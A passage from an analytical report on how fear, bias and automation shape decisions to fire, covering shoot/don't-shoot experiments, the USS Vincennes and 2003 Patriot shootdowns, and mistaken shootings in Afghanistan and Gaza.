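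Ambiguity did change their decisions. Cantelon and colleagues blended the two camouflage patterns on some figures, so that a friend's uniform was 65 per cent friendly and 35 per cent hostile. The soldiers shot 11 or 12 per cent of the friends in clear uniforms and 27 to 29 per cent of those in blended ones. They became worse at telling friend from foe and more inclined to shoot when unsure. The experiment involved only soldiers' uniforms, but the same habit would be dangerous around civilians. Under the law of war, soldiers who doubt whether someone is a civilian should lean towards holding fire.

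Fear's effect on aim is better established. Heller reports that Nicky Nibbeling and colleagues (2014) found that experienced infantrymen shot 20 to 40 per cent less accurately under high anxiety. Their paper also covered fatigue from exercise, which seems to do less harm. In *Physical Stress and Determinants of Shooting Performance Among Norwegian Special Forces Operators*, Buskerud, Abrahamsen and Solberg (2022) had 30 men sprint 200 metres uphill and then shoot. Their shots spread more widely, but they still hit the target 92 per cent of the time and fired their five rounds about 15 seconds faster. The men were elite soldiers, however, and were not under fire.

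Poor aim is a different failure from choosing the wrong person to shoot, but it also endangers civilians. Even when the decision to fire was right, a bullet that misses may hit somebody behind the target.

### Who looks like a threat

A shooter may also apply different thresholds to different people. In 2002, the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues found that American students playing a shooting game needed less evidence to fire at Black men than at white men. Kevin Fleming and colleagues (2010) linked false positives in a weapon-identification task to cultural stereotypes and perceived threat. Trained people seem able to correct some of this bias. *Pulling away from the trigger* describes a later comparison by Correll in which police officers told armed from unarmed suspects better than civilians did and showed no racial bias in whom they shot. In that comparison, the officers still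 took longer to decide about unarmed Black suspects than about unarmed white ones.

Recent results are less consistent. Li and Cui describe one experiment in which 106 young Americans shot more unarmed white men than unarmed Black men, perhaps because they were overcorrecting. In another, with 49 police trainees in virtual reality, stress increased wrongful shots among those who believed most strongly in fixed racial differences, but not among the rest. So stress may make prejudice worse in people who already have it. That is a serious possibility for soldiers fighting in a country where everyone looks foreign to them, but these experiments were about American police work.

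### One hundred encounters

Suppose that frightened police officers or soldiers meet 100 people, of whom 90 are no threat. At the Dutch officers' low-anxiety error rate they would shoot 90 × 0.118, or between ten and eleven, of the harmless people. At the high-anxiety rate, the figure is between sixteen and seventeen. Fear would account for about six extra wrongful shots. The numbers change with the share of real threats:

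| Threats among 100 people | Wrongful shots, low anxiety | Wrongful shots, high anxiety | Harmless people as a share of all those shot at, high anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 18.1 | 95% |
| 10 | 10.6 | 16.5 | 62% |
| 50 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 15% |
| 90 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2% |

The last column assumes that the shooters fire at every real threat. An error rate that looks tolerable in a firefight would be appalling at a checkpoint, because nearly everyone there is a civilian. Most of the people shot at the checkpoint would be civilians, even if the shooters were calm.

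The table overstates the danger where threats are rare, because error rates vary with how common threats are. People who meet many threats come to expect them. In Head's test, soldiers were supposed to shoot at four targets in five, and even rested soldiers wrongly fired at almost a third of the no-shoot silhouettes. A soldier who has let 500 harmless cars through his checkpoint will probably need more evidence before he fires at the next one, unless a bomb went off there that morning.

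Whether an anxious officer is a safeguard depends on the alternative. The anxious officers would still spare about 74 of the 90 harmless people, while a weapon that fired at every human shape would spare none. But if every shot killed, they would kill about six more harmless people than calm officers would.

The choice of threshold is partly moral. If a shooter has a sensitivity of 2.0, the value for Head's soldiers after the documentary, and one person in ten is a threat, he will make the fewest errors by firing only when a threat would be at least nine times as likely as a harmless person to produce what he sees. Out of 100 people, he would then shoot fewer than two of the 90 who are harmless, but he would also fail to fire at more than half of the ten threats. Few soldiers would accept that risk to themselves and their friends. How much of it they ought to accept for the sake of civilians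 depends on how those lives are valued, which can't be settled by signal detection theory.

An autonomous weapon would also need a threshold for firing. Its designers or commanders would set the threshold beforehand, and fear could not lower it during an attack. They could also set it higher than any soldier would tolerate, because holding fire too long would risk a machine rather than a soldier's life. These are advantages if the machine distinguishes threats from non-threats at least as well as a person does, but none of these experiments tested a machine this way.

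### Practising under fire

Shooters can learn to aim well while somebody shoots back. *Facing the fear*, a review of pressure training for musicians, describes a 2008 trial in which 17 police officers shot worse at an opponent who returned fire than at cardboard targets. One group no longer shot worse under fire after three one-hour sessions against such an opponent. Officers who practised on cardboard for the same time did not improve. Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, repeated the finding with 27 officers, using coloured-soap cartridges.

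The decision to fire has been harder to improve than aim. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues later divided 57 officers into four groups. One practised with videos, another practised with videos under threat from the air cannon, a third practised under threat in live exercises, and the fourth had no extra training. Before the three weeks of practice, the officers wrongly shot 9.7 per cent of unarmed suspects under low threat and 16.5 per cent under high threat. The gap between low and high threat remained afterwards. The groups had only 10 to 18 members each, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but it found no sign of the rapid improvement that similar training had brought to aim.

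Other kinds of training look more promising, though mostly in tests that did not compare frightened shooters with calm ones. Martaindale, a police-training researcher in Texas, gave people 20 minutes of practice in finding the object in a suspect's hand. In a randomised trial with 87 participants, the trained group made a third as many decision errors as the control group and found the object about 16 per cent faster. *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* reported support for training the underlying mental abilities in working officers who fired live ammunition. Both approaches aim to improve how people look and how well they stop themselves from firing. If frightened officers fire at the first glimpse of a suspect, they need the second skill as much as the first.

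Two German trials from 2024 show how easily a test can miss this problem. *When failure is not an option* tested working police officers. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* repeated the approach with cadets, who fired replica pistols at scenes projected on a paper screen. Training made people faster. But according to Li and Cui, both officers and cadets almost always held their fire when the person on the screen was harmless, so the training had hardly any wrongful shots to prevent. A wrongful-shot rate of 12 or 18 per cent is therefore not a fixed property of police officers, since it can fall close to zero with a different film and a little more time.

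Experience seems to help some people a great deal. *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* cites a meta-analysis which found that stress harmed shooting performance less in people with more years of service. Li and Cui describe a Canadian comparison in which 11 elite officers wrongly shot a man with a phone in 18 per cent of trials, against 62 per cent for 13 novices, who tended to glance at their own weapon at the last moment. In a Dutch experiment, members of a specialised arrest team shot as accurately under return fire as without it. But they barely became anxious, unlike ordinary officers, so the experiment did not show that they could shoot well while afraid. Police forces also select such people for their nerve, so it is hard to credit their performance to training alone.

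More experience can also go with worse decisions. *A Reasonable Officer* reports on 122 Canadian officers in a realistic scenario where a man threatened to harm himself with a knife. Thirty-four made at least one lethal mistake. Fourteen shot the man while he was a danger only to himself, and 25 shot a bystander who had quickly pulled out a phone to film. Each additional level of training was associated with 37 per cent higher odds of shooting the man with the knife, and each year of service with 12 per cent higher odds. Better-trained officers may differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general trust in veterans' judgment.

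### From the screen to the battlefield

Heller uses these experiments as evidence about soldiers in combat, but some of the inferences require large assumptions. A police officer facing a single suspect at five metres must normally hold his fire unless someone is in danger, whereas a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat to him, often at a distance where he can't see a face. Because their thresholds for shooting differ, the same amount of fear might produce quite different numbers of wrongful shots.

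There is little research on soldiers themselves. BRAIC's *New publication about the negative effects of acute stress on decision-making* (2024), a notice from a Dutch brain-research centre, concludes that stress generally harms decisions, but the studies it relies on used civilians or animals. Soldiers are also hard to stress in a laboratory. *Performing when it matters*, a doctoral thesis, describes trained military participants who worked through simulated combat in high heat. Their heartbeats changed, but their stress hormones did not rise, and most measures of their thinking stayed stable. This might mean that soldiers are resilient, or that simulated combat in the heat does not reproduce the stress of battle.

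Plastic balls and electric shocks hurt, but they do not make shooters fear for their lives. If wrongful shots keep increasing with fear, the experiments understate how often they happen in war. Hit rates suggest that this may be the case. Heller cites figures from New York, where police officers who returned fire in real gunfights between 1998 and 2006 hit their opponent 18 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the Dutch officers with the cannon on. Darkness, distance and moving opponents must explain part of that difference.

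The experiments also leave out the people around a soldier. He usually has a squad, a commander who has told him what to expect, and rules about when he may open fire. A comrade may shout that the person they are facing is unarmed, or he may fire first, which may persuade the others that there is a threat. No experiment described here had a second shooter, so the experiments don't show which happens more often.

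Shooting a surrendering man in a video is only a mistake in a test, so an officer has little reason to hold back out of any reluctance to kill. In life, that reluctance can be strong. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training*, a study of German cadets, mentions research on Norwegian police in real confrontations, who tended to hold their fire until a threat had turned into an actual attack, even when waiting put them in danger.

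## Air defence crews: USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

In most of the experiments with police officers and soldiers, one shooter judged one possible target by sight. An air defence crew divides the decision among many people and gets nearly all its information about the target from computer screens. The computer also keeps a record, so investigators can compare what it detected with what the crew believed, which they cannot do for a soldier in a street.

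### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once. Aegis worked properly that morning and recorded the airliner's height, speed and position from take-off until the missiles hit.

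The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) consists of a report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty and comments by two more senior officers, General George Crist and Admiral William Crowe. By their account, the crew of the Vincennes was already in a battle with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. A gunboat had fired on the ship's helicopter at about 9:45 local time, and the Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, headed for the boats at high speed. The two ships opened fire at 10:13. Four minutes later, and 27 minutes behind schedule, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

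| Time | What Aegis recorded (distances in nautical miles) | What happened on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown-assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | Operators follow it on their screens, and one checks the airline timetable |
| 10:19 | About 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning, on the military distress channel |
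| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | A sailor reports a code linked to F-14 fighters; the aircraft gets the label "F-14"; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain tells his superiors that he will fire at 20 miles unless it turns away; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, then 14 miles, 12,000 feet | A petty officer reports that the aircraft is descending; the captain decides to fire |
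| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, still climbing | Two missiles leave the ship and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio signal with a code. The airliner sent the same civilian code throughout. The military code that the sailor reported at 10:20 probably came from an aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that read transponder codes did not automatically follow the selected aircraft. It kept reading signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds, and the weather was carrying radio signals unusually far.

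The crew sent repeated warnings and took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. But they sent more of these warnings on the military channel than on the civilian distress channel, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy taking off and talking to two control centres to monitor the civilian one. Even if he had heard the warnings, he might not have realised they were meant for him, because they gave a course and speed but not his transponder code.

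Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible air threat about four minutes before he fired, but he kept most of his attention on the gunboats. After one gun jammed, the ship turned so hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear that books and loose equipment fell off the desks around him. He had said he would fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited because nobody had detected radar signals from it. He waited less than two minutes, and in that time the crew gave him worse information than he already had.

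### Fitting the evidence to an attack

The petty officer who tracked aircraft for the command team called out the airliner's range and height whenever the voice circuit was free. His reports were correct until it was about 15 miles away. He then began to report, shouting towards the end, that it was descending and gaining speed, though his own console would have shown a steady climb.

Because the testimony didn't match the tapes, Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment," in which a person who is sure what is happening may reject facts that don't fit or misperceive them so that they do. The petty officer was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking F-14 would be expected to dive. Crist also thought that fatigue and the strain of combat had affected him. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, so their diagnosis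 was retrospective, and nobody had measured how tired or frightened the man was.

Fogarty also offered a more ordinary explanation, that someone confused the aircraft's range with its altitude. As the aircraft approached, its range fell through eleven, ten and nine miles. A listener who heard only those numbers could have taken them for thousands of feet, or the petty officer could have read the wrong line of his display. The petty officer's testimony fits this mix-up quite well, since he remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was actually at almost 13,000 feet and ten miles away. Stress makes such slips more likely, but people also make them when calm.

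Other members of the crew remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet at the moment of firing. Aegis did record that height, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. These crew members had apparently remembered a real reading but placed it too early. Like Charles Morgan's survival-school trainees, they were poor witnesses to what they had perceived under stress.

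The Vincennes crew could explain away almost every sign that the aircraft was harmless. It was sending a civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft sometimes did that too. It was inside a civilian air corridor, but an attacker might use one as cover. It gave off no radar signals, but an F-14 can fly with its radar switched off. Each explanation was reasonable, but together they meant that almost nothing short of a change of course could have persuaded the crew that the aircraft was an airliner.

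Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why this is so easy to do in air defence. About a dozen facts bear on whether an aircraft is a threat, and few of them are conclusive. An aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally safe to ignore and one below 10,000 is more worrying, but many threatening and harmless aircraft fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be aiming, or may have an innocent reason. When officers have several aircraft to follow, there are soon more facts than anyone can remember. Experienced officers therefore recognise a pattern from memory and build a story that accounts for the evidence, rather than weighing every possibility. This is fast and usually works, but it fails when the first pattern they recognise is the wrong one.

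Their research belonged to a programme that the US Navy set up after the Vincennes shooting and an earlier disaster of the opposite kind. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles after the ship's captain judged that the aircraft was no threat. In Arcadia Cognerati's *Why High Functioning Teams Fail with Dr Joan Johnston*, Johnston, a Navy psychologist whose work grew out of the Vincennes case, says that overload and time pressure narrow attention and lead teams to look for information that confirms what they already assume. She does not make fear a condition for this confirmation bias.

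### Experiments on the order of information

Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick tested trained officers in the safety of simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. The officers operated Patriot, the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Adelman and Bresnick found that, under certain conditions, the officers identified the same aircraft differently, and took different action against it, depending on the order in which they received the same information (*Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, 1995).

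In principle the order should make no difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unknown aircraft is ten times as likely to be an airliner as an attacker. A military code is 20 times as likely to come from an attacker, and a steady climb is one-fifth as likely. The odds that it is an attacker are then:

1/10 × 20 × 1/5 = 0.4, or a probability of about 29 per cent

The product is the same whichever fact comes first. But an operator who hears about the military code and then explains away the climb leaves out the last factor. His odds stay at 1/10 × 20 = 2, or a probability of 67 per cent. (The sum assumes that the two facts are independent. In real flight the sequence can itself mean something, as when an aircraft leaves a safe corridor after a warning.)

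Adelman, in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, found that officers kept to their first impression if they could explain away the latest information, and otherwise followed the latest information. This condition closely fits the Vincennes case. Pairs of officers working together showed the same effect, so a second officer does not necessarily provide an independent judgment.

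Experience doesn't seem to remove bias either. The officer who advised Rogers on the air threat had served on the Vincennes for five years. In a 1993 study of anti-air warfare, Bruce Perrin and colleagues found that experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. An expert may still notice more and work faster, but he also fits new facts to the patterns that let him decide quickly.

### Stress, displays and posture

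One interpretation of the shooting is that Aegis provided accurate data and frightened people distorted it. Fogarty came close to this view when he wrote that if Rogers had relied on Aegis data alone, he "might not have engaged". Crist particularly blamed the officer who advised Rogers for passing on reports of a descent without looking at the console in front of him. The officer told the inquiry that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and trusted. Crist issued him a letter of censure, but Crowe and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

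The timing is a reason not to give the false reports of a descent too much weight. Rogers first heard that the aircraft was descending only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. By then it had been labelled an F-14 for about three minutes, and he had already asked permission to shoot. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal", whereas Crowe thought it unlikely that this one item decided the matter. They had the same evidence, and it does not establish whether Rogers would have fired without the error.

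On the second reading, the equipment, the crew's organisation and the captain's own conduct had made the crew likely to fail. Much of the report supports this view. The large screens that Rogers watched could not show altitude as it changed, so he had to ask someone or turn to a smaller display. One screen showed the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line, and Rogers thought it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre. The voice circuits were so crowded that the crew had to switch between them. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and given that officer's old post to a man who had not finished qualifying for it. Crist concluded that this removed a check on the information coming from the consoles.

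Intelligence had also primed the crew to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the ship had received warnings of an attack around the Fourth of July. In the previous month American ships had challenged 150 aircraft or vessels by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners. A crew going by that experience would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But the area's control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July. The crew needed to consider both the past challenges and the volume of commercial traffic, which made an airliner far more likely than they would have judged from the challenges alone.

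Policy had already set a low threshold for firing, though fear may have lowered it further. After the attack on the Stark, American commanders told their captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Crowe wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft "until proved otherwise". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, he also told reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. The law of war puts the burden of proof the other way, since it presumes civilian status.

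It is harder to judge from the official record whether Rogers was too aggressive, because the Navy was examining its own conduct. Before Rogers opened fire on the gunboats, a superior asked him to verify that they were not leaving, and he replied that they were coming closer. Fogarty accepted this and found that Rogers had acted prudently. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby frigate, USS Sides, wrote in 1989 that the shooting down of the airliner was the climax of an aggressiveness Rogers had already shown. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged on television that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired the missiles. If Carlson was right, the two readings overlap, because a captain who seeks out a battle also puts his crew under the stress of combat.

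The Sides gives a rough comparison. She was about 18 miles away and had no part in the gunfight, and her radar showed the same climbing aircraft. At least two of her crew took it for one of the regular flights carrying pilgrims, and there was shouting in the control room about a commercial aircraft. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, the crew classed it as non-hostile and turned to other things seconds before the Vincennes fired. Carlson's reasons were partly that the aircraft would not pass close to his own ship and that an F-14 was a poor weapon against ships. He could reach that judgement without deciding that it was an airliner, so the case does not prove that calmer people read the data correctly. The published timeline contains no message from the Sides urging the Vincennes to reconsider, and nearly all the students who held their fire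 in Larsen's experiment kept quiet too.

Neither account is enough alone. A badly designed code reader and a tense situation can explain how the crew mistook an airliner for an F-14, but not why several people believed it was diving while their consoles showed it climbing. Overload and expectation are the best available explanation for that second error.

### What an automatic mode would have done

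An Aegis crew can enter conditions in advance and let the computer fire at anything that meets them. Whether the computer would have fired at the airliner would have depended on those conditions. Aegis recorded the airliner's climb correctly, but that would not necessarily have prevented the shootdown. The system measured height and speed and, as Crowe pointed out, had never been able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking.

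A rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within 20 miles would have killed the same people more than a minute sooner. Under a rule that required a descent, or a military code in the computer's own record, the ship would not have fired. But it also would not have fired at an attacker that climbed away from the airport sending a civilian code, which is what the crew feared this aircraft was. The crew had labelled the aircraft an F-14 in the system, so a rule based on that label would have repeated their mistake without accounting for their doubt.

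The Navy blanked out the section on the rules in the ship's computers in the public version of the report, so the public record doesn't show which rules would have applied. It does show that one of the ship's two close-range guns was set to automatic with "hold fire" on, and that the other was out of order. Fogarty remarked that Rogers might have held fire based on the computer's data. That remark is about a person reading accurate figures, and it supports better displays at least as much as automatic firing.

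### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews made the reverse mistake by acting on incorrect information from their computer.

At 2:48 am on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on an American Patriot battery's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the crew. Such missiles home in on radars. The crew sent the signal that prompts a friendly aircraft's transponder to identify it, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

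The British board of inquiry named eight contributory factors:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile drew on models from all over the world. It was so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could match it.
- The rules for firing in self-defence were not strict enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had wrongly classified.
- The Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised on generic threats, with little attention to those they might meet in Iraq or to spotting false alarms.
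- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery, so they had a poor picture of the traffic around them.
- They had not loaded one set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, of which the airmen knew nothing.
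- Planners had not allowed for the position of the Patriot batteries when they laid down routes for returning aircraft.
- The instructions to airmen about flying without a working transponder were misleading.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the symbol had been accurate, waiting might have killed them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed the procedures and there was no negligence. The British report described them as fully trained, although they were described in The Register (2004) as inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology.

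The board listed neither fear nor fatigue. The crew may have felt both, since it was the middle of the night and they believed a missile was heading for them. But the shooting can be explained without either, by trained people following a procedure based on a wrong classification. It is strong evidence about time pressure and reliance on machines, but it only weakly supports the claim that combat stress distorts judgement.

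On 2 April, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White when they hit the F/A-18 he was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. This time the system had classified the aircraft as an attacking ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in his 2018 book *Army of None* that a commander responded to the false track by ordering the launchers to a state of readiness. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. If that account is right, the people in charge readied the launchers believing they would still get to decide whether to fire.

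The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootings. The Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. But those nine missiles arrived amid 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The designers had intended the largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects on the screen would be hostile and crews would have no time to check each one.

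Real missiles were rare, which creates the same problem as at a checkpoint where nearly everyone is a civilian. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would still have produced about eight false alarms, so almost half of all alarms would have been false. A crew could have excellent reasons to consider the system accurate and still be badly wrong to believe any particular alarm. Patriot batteries actually fired at nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft.

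The Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing the military identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises, and improving the links between air defence units. Each change would have helped the Tornado's crew without requiring Patriot operators to be braver or calmer.

### Automation bias and its opposite

A person can follow a machine's wrong advice, as the first Patriot crew did, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no alarm. Psychologists count both as automation bias, which can affect even diligent people who know that computers make mistakes. Checking takes effort, and when a system is nearly always right, almost every check proves unnecessary, so people learn to check less. They also get less practice at the task the machine has taken over, so they are less able to do it when they need to. And because the machine's answer comes first, they tend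 to interpret everything else in light of it, as the Vincennes crew did with the label F-14.

Time pressure makes all this worse, and so does an institution that teaches operators to trust the computer. A Patriot operator who overruled it would have been going against his training on a hunch, with a minute to decide and his own unit apparently the target. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who later led the effort to improve operators' vigilance, attributed the shootings to a complex mixture of human and machine failures. Automation had changed the operators' job from tracking and engaging aircraft to supervising a computer that did so. The Army's own board of inquiry asked for a reassessment of how much expertise the new job needs.

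Unwarranted distrust has a different source, which is that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than might be expected, particularly when they can see the mistakes but not the reasons for them. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) gave students an automated aid for spotting camouflaged soldiers. The students trusted it at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless somebody had explained why it might go wrong. An air defence crew with this attitude could ignore a correct alarm and lose its ship.

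The largest recent experiment found both tendencies in the general public. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A soldier who has learned how to operate a system, but not how it fails, might well be among those who know a little. The experiment did not test soldiers, however, and the best evidence on trained air defence crews still comes from simulators and from incidents like these.

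The Vincennes crew trusted their equipment too much and then too little, within four minutes. They accepted a code from one device without asking whether it belonged to the aircraft on the screen, then believed a colleague over the altitude shown on their consoles. The case is often cited as an example of people ignoring a good machine, but that describes only the second mistake. Advice to trust the computer more would have helped with that mistake and encouraged the first.

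The crews had no good way to tell which reading to trust. Patriot's operators could do little to check the computer because nearly everything they knew came from it, and once they had seen its classification, their agreement added almost nothing. Officers who approve targets proposed by an AI system can be in the same position even when no missile is coming towards them. The people best placed to object in 1988 and 2003 had another source of information, such as the sailors on the Sides who recognised a pilgrim flight. The Register reports that during another Patriot scare in Iraq, a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!" The protection a fallible checker gives depends heavily on whether he makes the same mistakes as the machine, a point on which Heller and his critics also disagree.

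## Close combat: mistaken shootings and soldiers who held their fire

In August 2009, three platoons of US Army Rangers landed in darkness on a ridge in Khost province, Afghanistan, to hunt fighters camped in the mountains. Ray Ramos, who led one of the platoons, describes in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) a decision he made twenty hours into the fight. His men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties, and smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, a machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, one of whom was nearly blinded by a ricochet.

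Everything Ramos knew suggested an enemy, but his sources may not have been independent. If each of three sources wrongly reports an enemy one time in ten, and they judge separately, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand. But if the snipers expect to see enemies because of the intercepts, and the machine-gunners because of the snipers, three reports may be little stronger evidence than one.

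Ramos still wants a human to make such decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, and that AI might have changed the outcome in Khost by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he objects to letting a machine decide in close combat on the ground, where enemies hide among civilians. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. A computer compares the image with patterns it has learned, which Ramos does not consider judgment.

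Little of this follows from what happened on the ridge. The Rangers there fired at the wrong location; they did not misread a child's intentions. A device that showed where every Ranger was might have prevented the mistake without any insight into anyone's mind. The humans had the context that Ramos values and still reached the wrong conclusion. A system that only calculates probabilities could still be right more often than a tired platoon, so the difference between computing and judging does not settle who makes fewer mistakes. But a machine that received only the same three reports would probably have fired too.

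The case fits Ramos's concession better than his main claim, since it shows a commander who needed an independent check. Whether AI would have provided one is uncertain. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American military AI reduced harm in Somalia.

Ramos's argument about responsibility is stronger. As soon as he learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call, he told his commander that the decision had been his. Admitting this did not help the two wounded men, but it is what the ICRC means when it says that a person must answer for each attack.

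### Three hostages in Gaza City

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed Alon Shamriz, Samer Talalka and Yotam Haim, three Israeli hostages who had escaped from Hamas. The army finished an inquiry within two weeks, so the public knows far more about this shooting than about most mistakes in close combat.

According to Ynetnews, a sniper in an army-held house saw the three at 9:42 on a sunny morning, from about 40 yards away, with a tree partly blocking his view. The army had marked the area "red", meaning it was closed to civilians and soldiers suspected anyone they saw there. The IDF's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023) adds that the men were shirtless and one was waving a white flag. The sniper took them for a threat and fired, killing Shamriz and Talalka, while Haim fled.

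Accounts differ on whether the sniper saw the makeshift flag. Israel National News reported that soldiers from his unit at first said he hadn't. *Battalion chief told hostage to approach* (Fabian, 2023) quotes the army's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, as later saying that the sniper had seen it and had truthfully reported this after the shooting. Ynetnews reports that the sniper claimed nobody was waving the flag, and that the army's footage showed the three standing with it for 20 to 30 seconds.

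If the sniper never saw the flag, a clearer view might have saved the hostages. If he saw it and fired anyway, he gave the most important piece of evidence too little weight. His briefing may have led him to do that, because soldiers who believe that only enemies can be in a place have a reason to treat a white flag as a trick.

After the first shots, commanders ordered the soldiers to hold their fire so that they could identify the third man. About fifteen minutes later, the battalion commander heard someone shouting "help" and "they are shooting at me" in Hebrew. He repeated the order and called to the man to come to him. Haim came out of a building towards him. Two soldiers, who according to the inquiry had not heard the order over the noise of a nearby tank, shot him dead. Some soldiers were also wearing earplugs after long days of combat, according to Ynetnews, and the army criticised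 the lack of control over the men in the building.

The battalion commander was in the same fight as the men who fired, and he did what critics of autonomous weapons expect of a human. He noticed evidence against the first impression, stopped to check it and tried to spare the man. But his invitation brought Haim into the view of soldiers who did not know about it. Unlike the students who held their fire in Larsen's experiment, the commander did warn the others, but his warning did not reach two of the soldiers.

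### Evidence that looked like a trap

The hostages had been leaving signs of their presence for days. The army's findings list three occasions on which soldiers came across such a sign and explained it away:

| Date | What soldiers found or heard | How they interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December | A note in Hebrew reading "Help" at the mouth of a tunnel, beside a Hamas member's identity card | Bait for an ambush |
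| 10 December | Cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew during a gun battle at a building | A trick to draw them into a building that might be rigged with explosives |
| 14 December | Signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the men would die | A trap, because barrels like those found in booby-trapped areas stood nearby |

After hearing the cries on 10 December, the soldiers withdrew and directed helicopter and tank fire at the building with the hostages still inside. A camera on an army dog that died in the fight recorded the hostages' voices, but nobody recovered the camera until after the hostages' deaths.

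The soldiers had reason to suspect a trap. Hamas had tried to lure them into rigged buildings before, and an ambush that week killed nine of their comrades. But like the crew of the Vincennes, who could explain away a civilian code and a civilian air corridor, they could now explain away evidence that they were wrong. Once soldiers expect the enemy to imitate hostages, a real hostage looks like a convincing imitation. This is confirmation bias, though it began with a sensible expectation, and it is hard to see what the three men could have written to overcome it.

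Fear in the street cannot fully explain the shooting, because photographs of the signs were sent up to a division, which reviewed and dismissed them. The sniper's battalion may not have known about the signs. Israel National News, citing the broadcaster Kan, reported that nobody had told the battalion about them when it relieved another one that morning.

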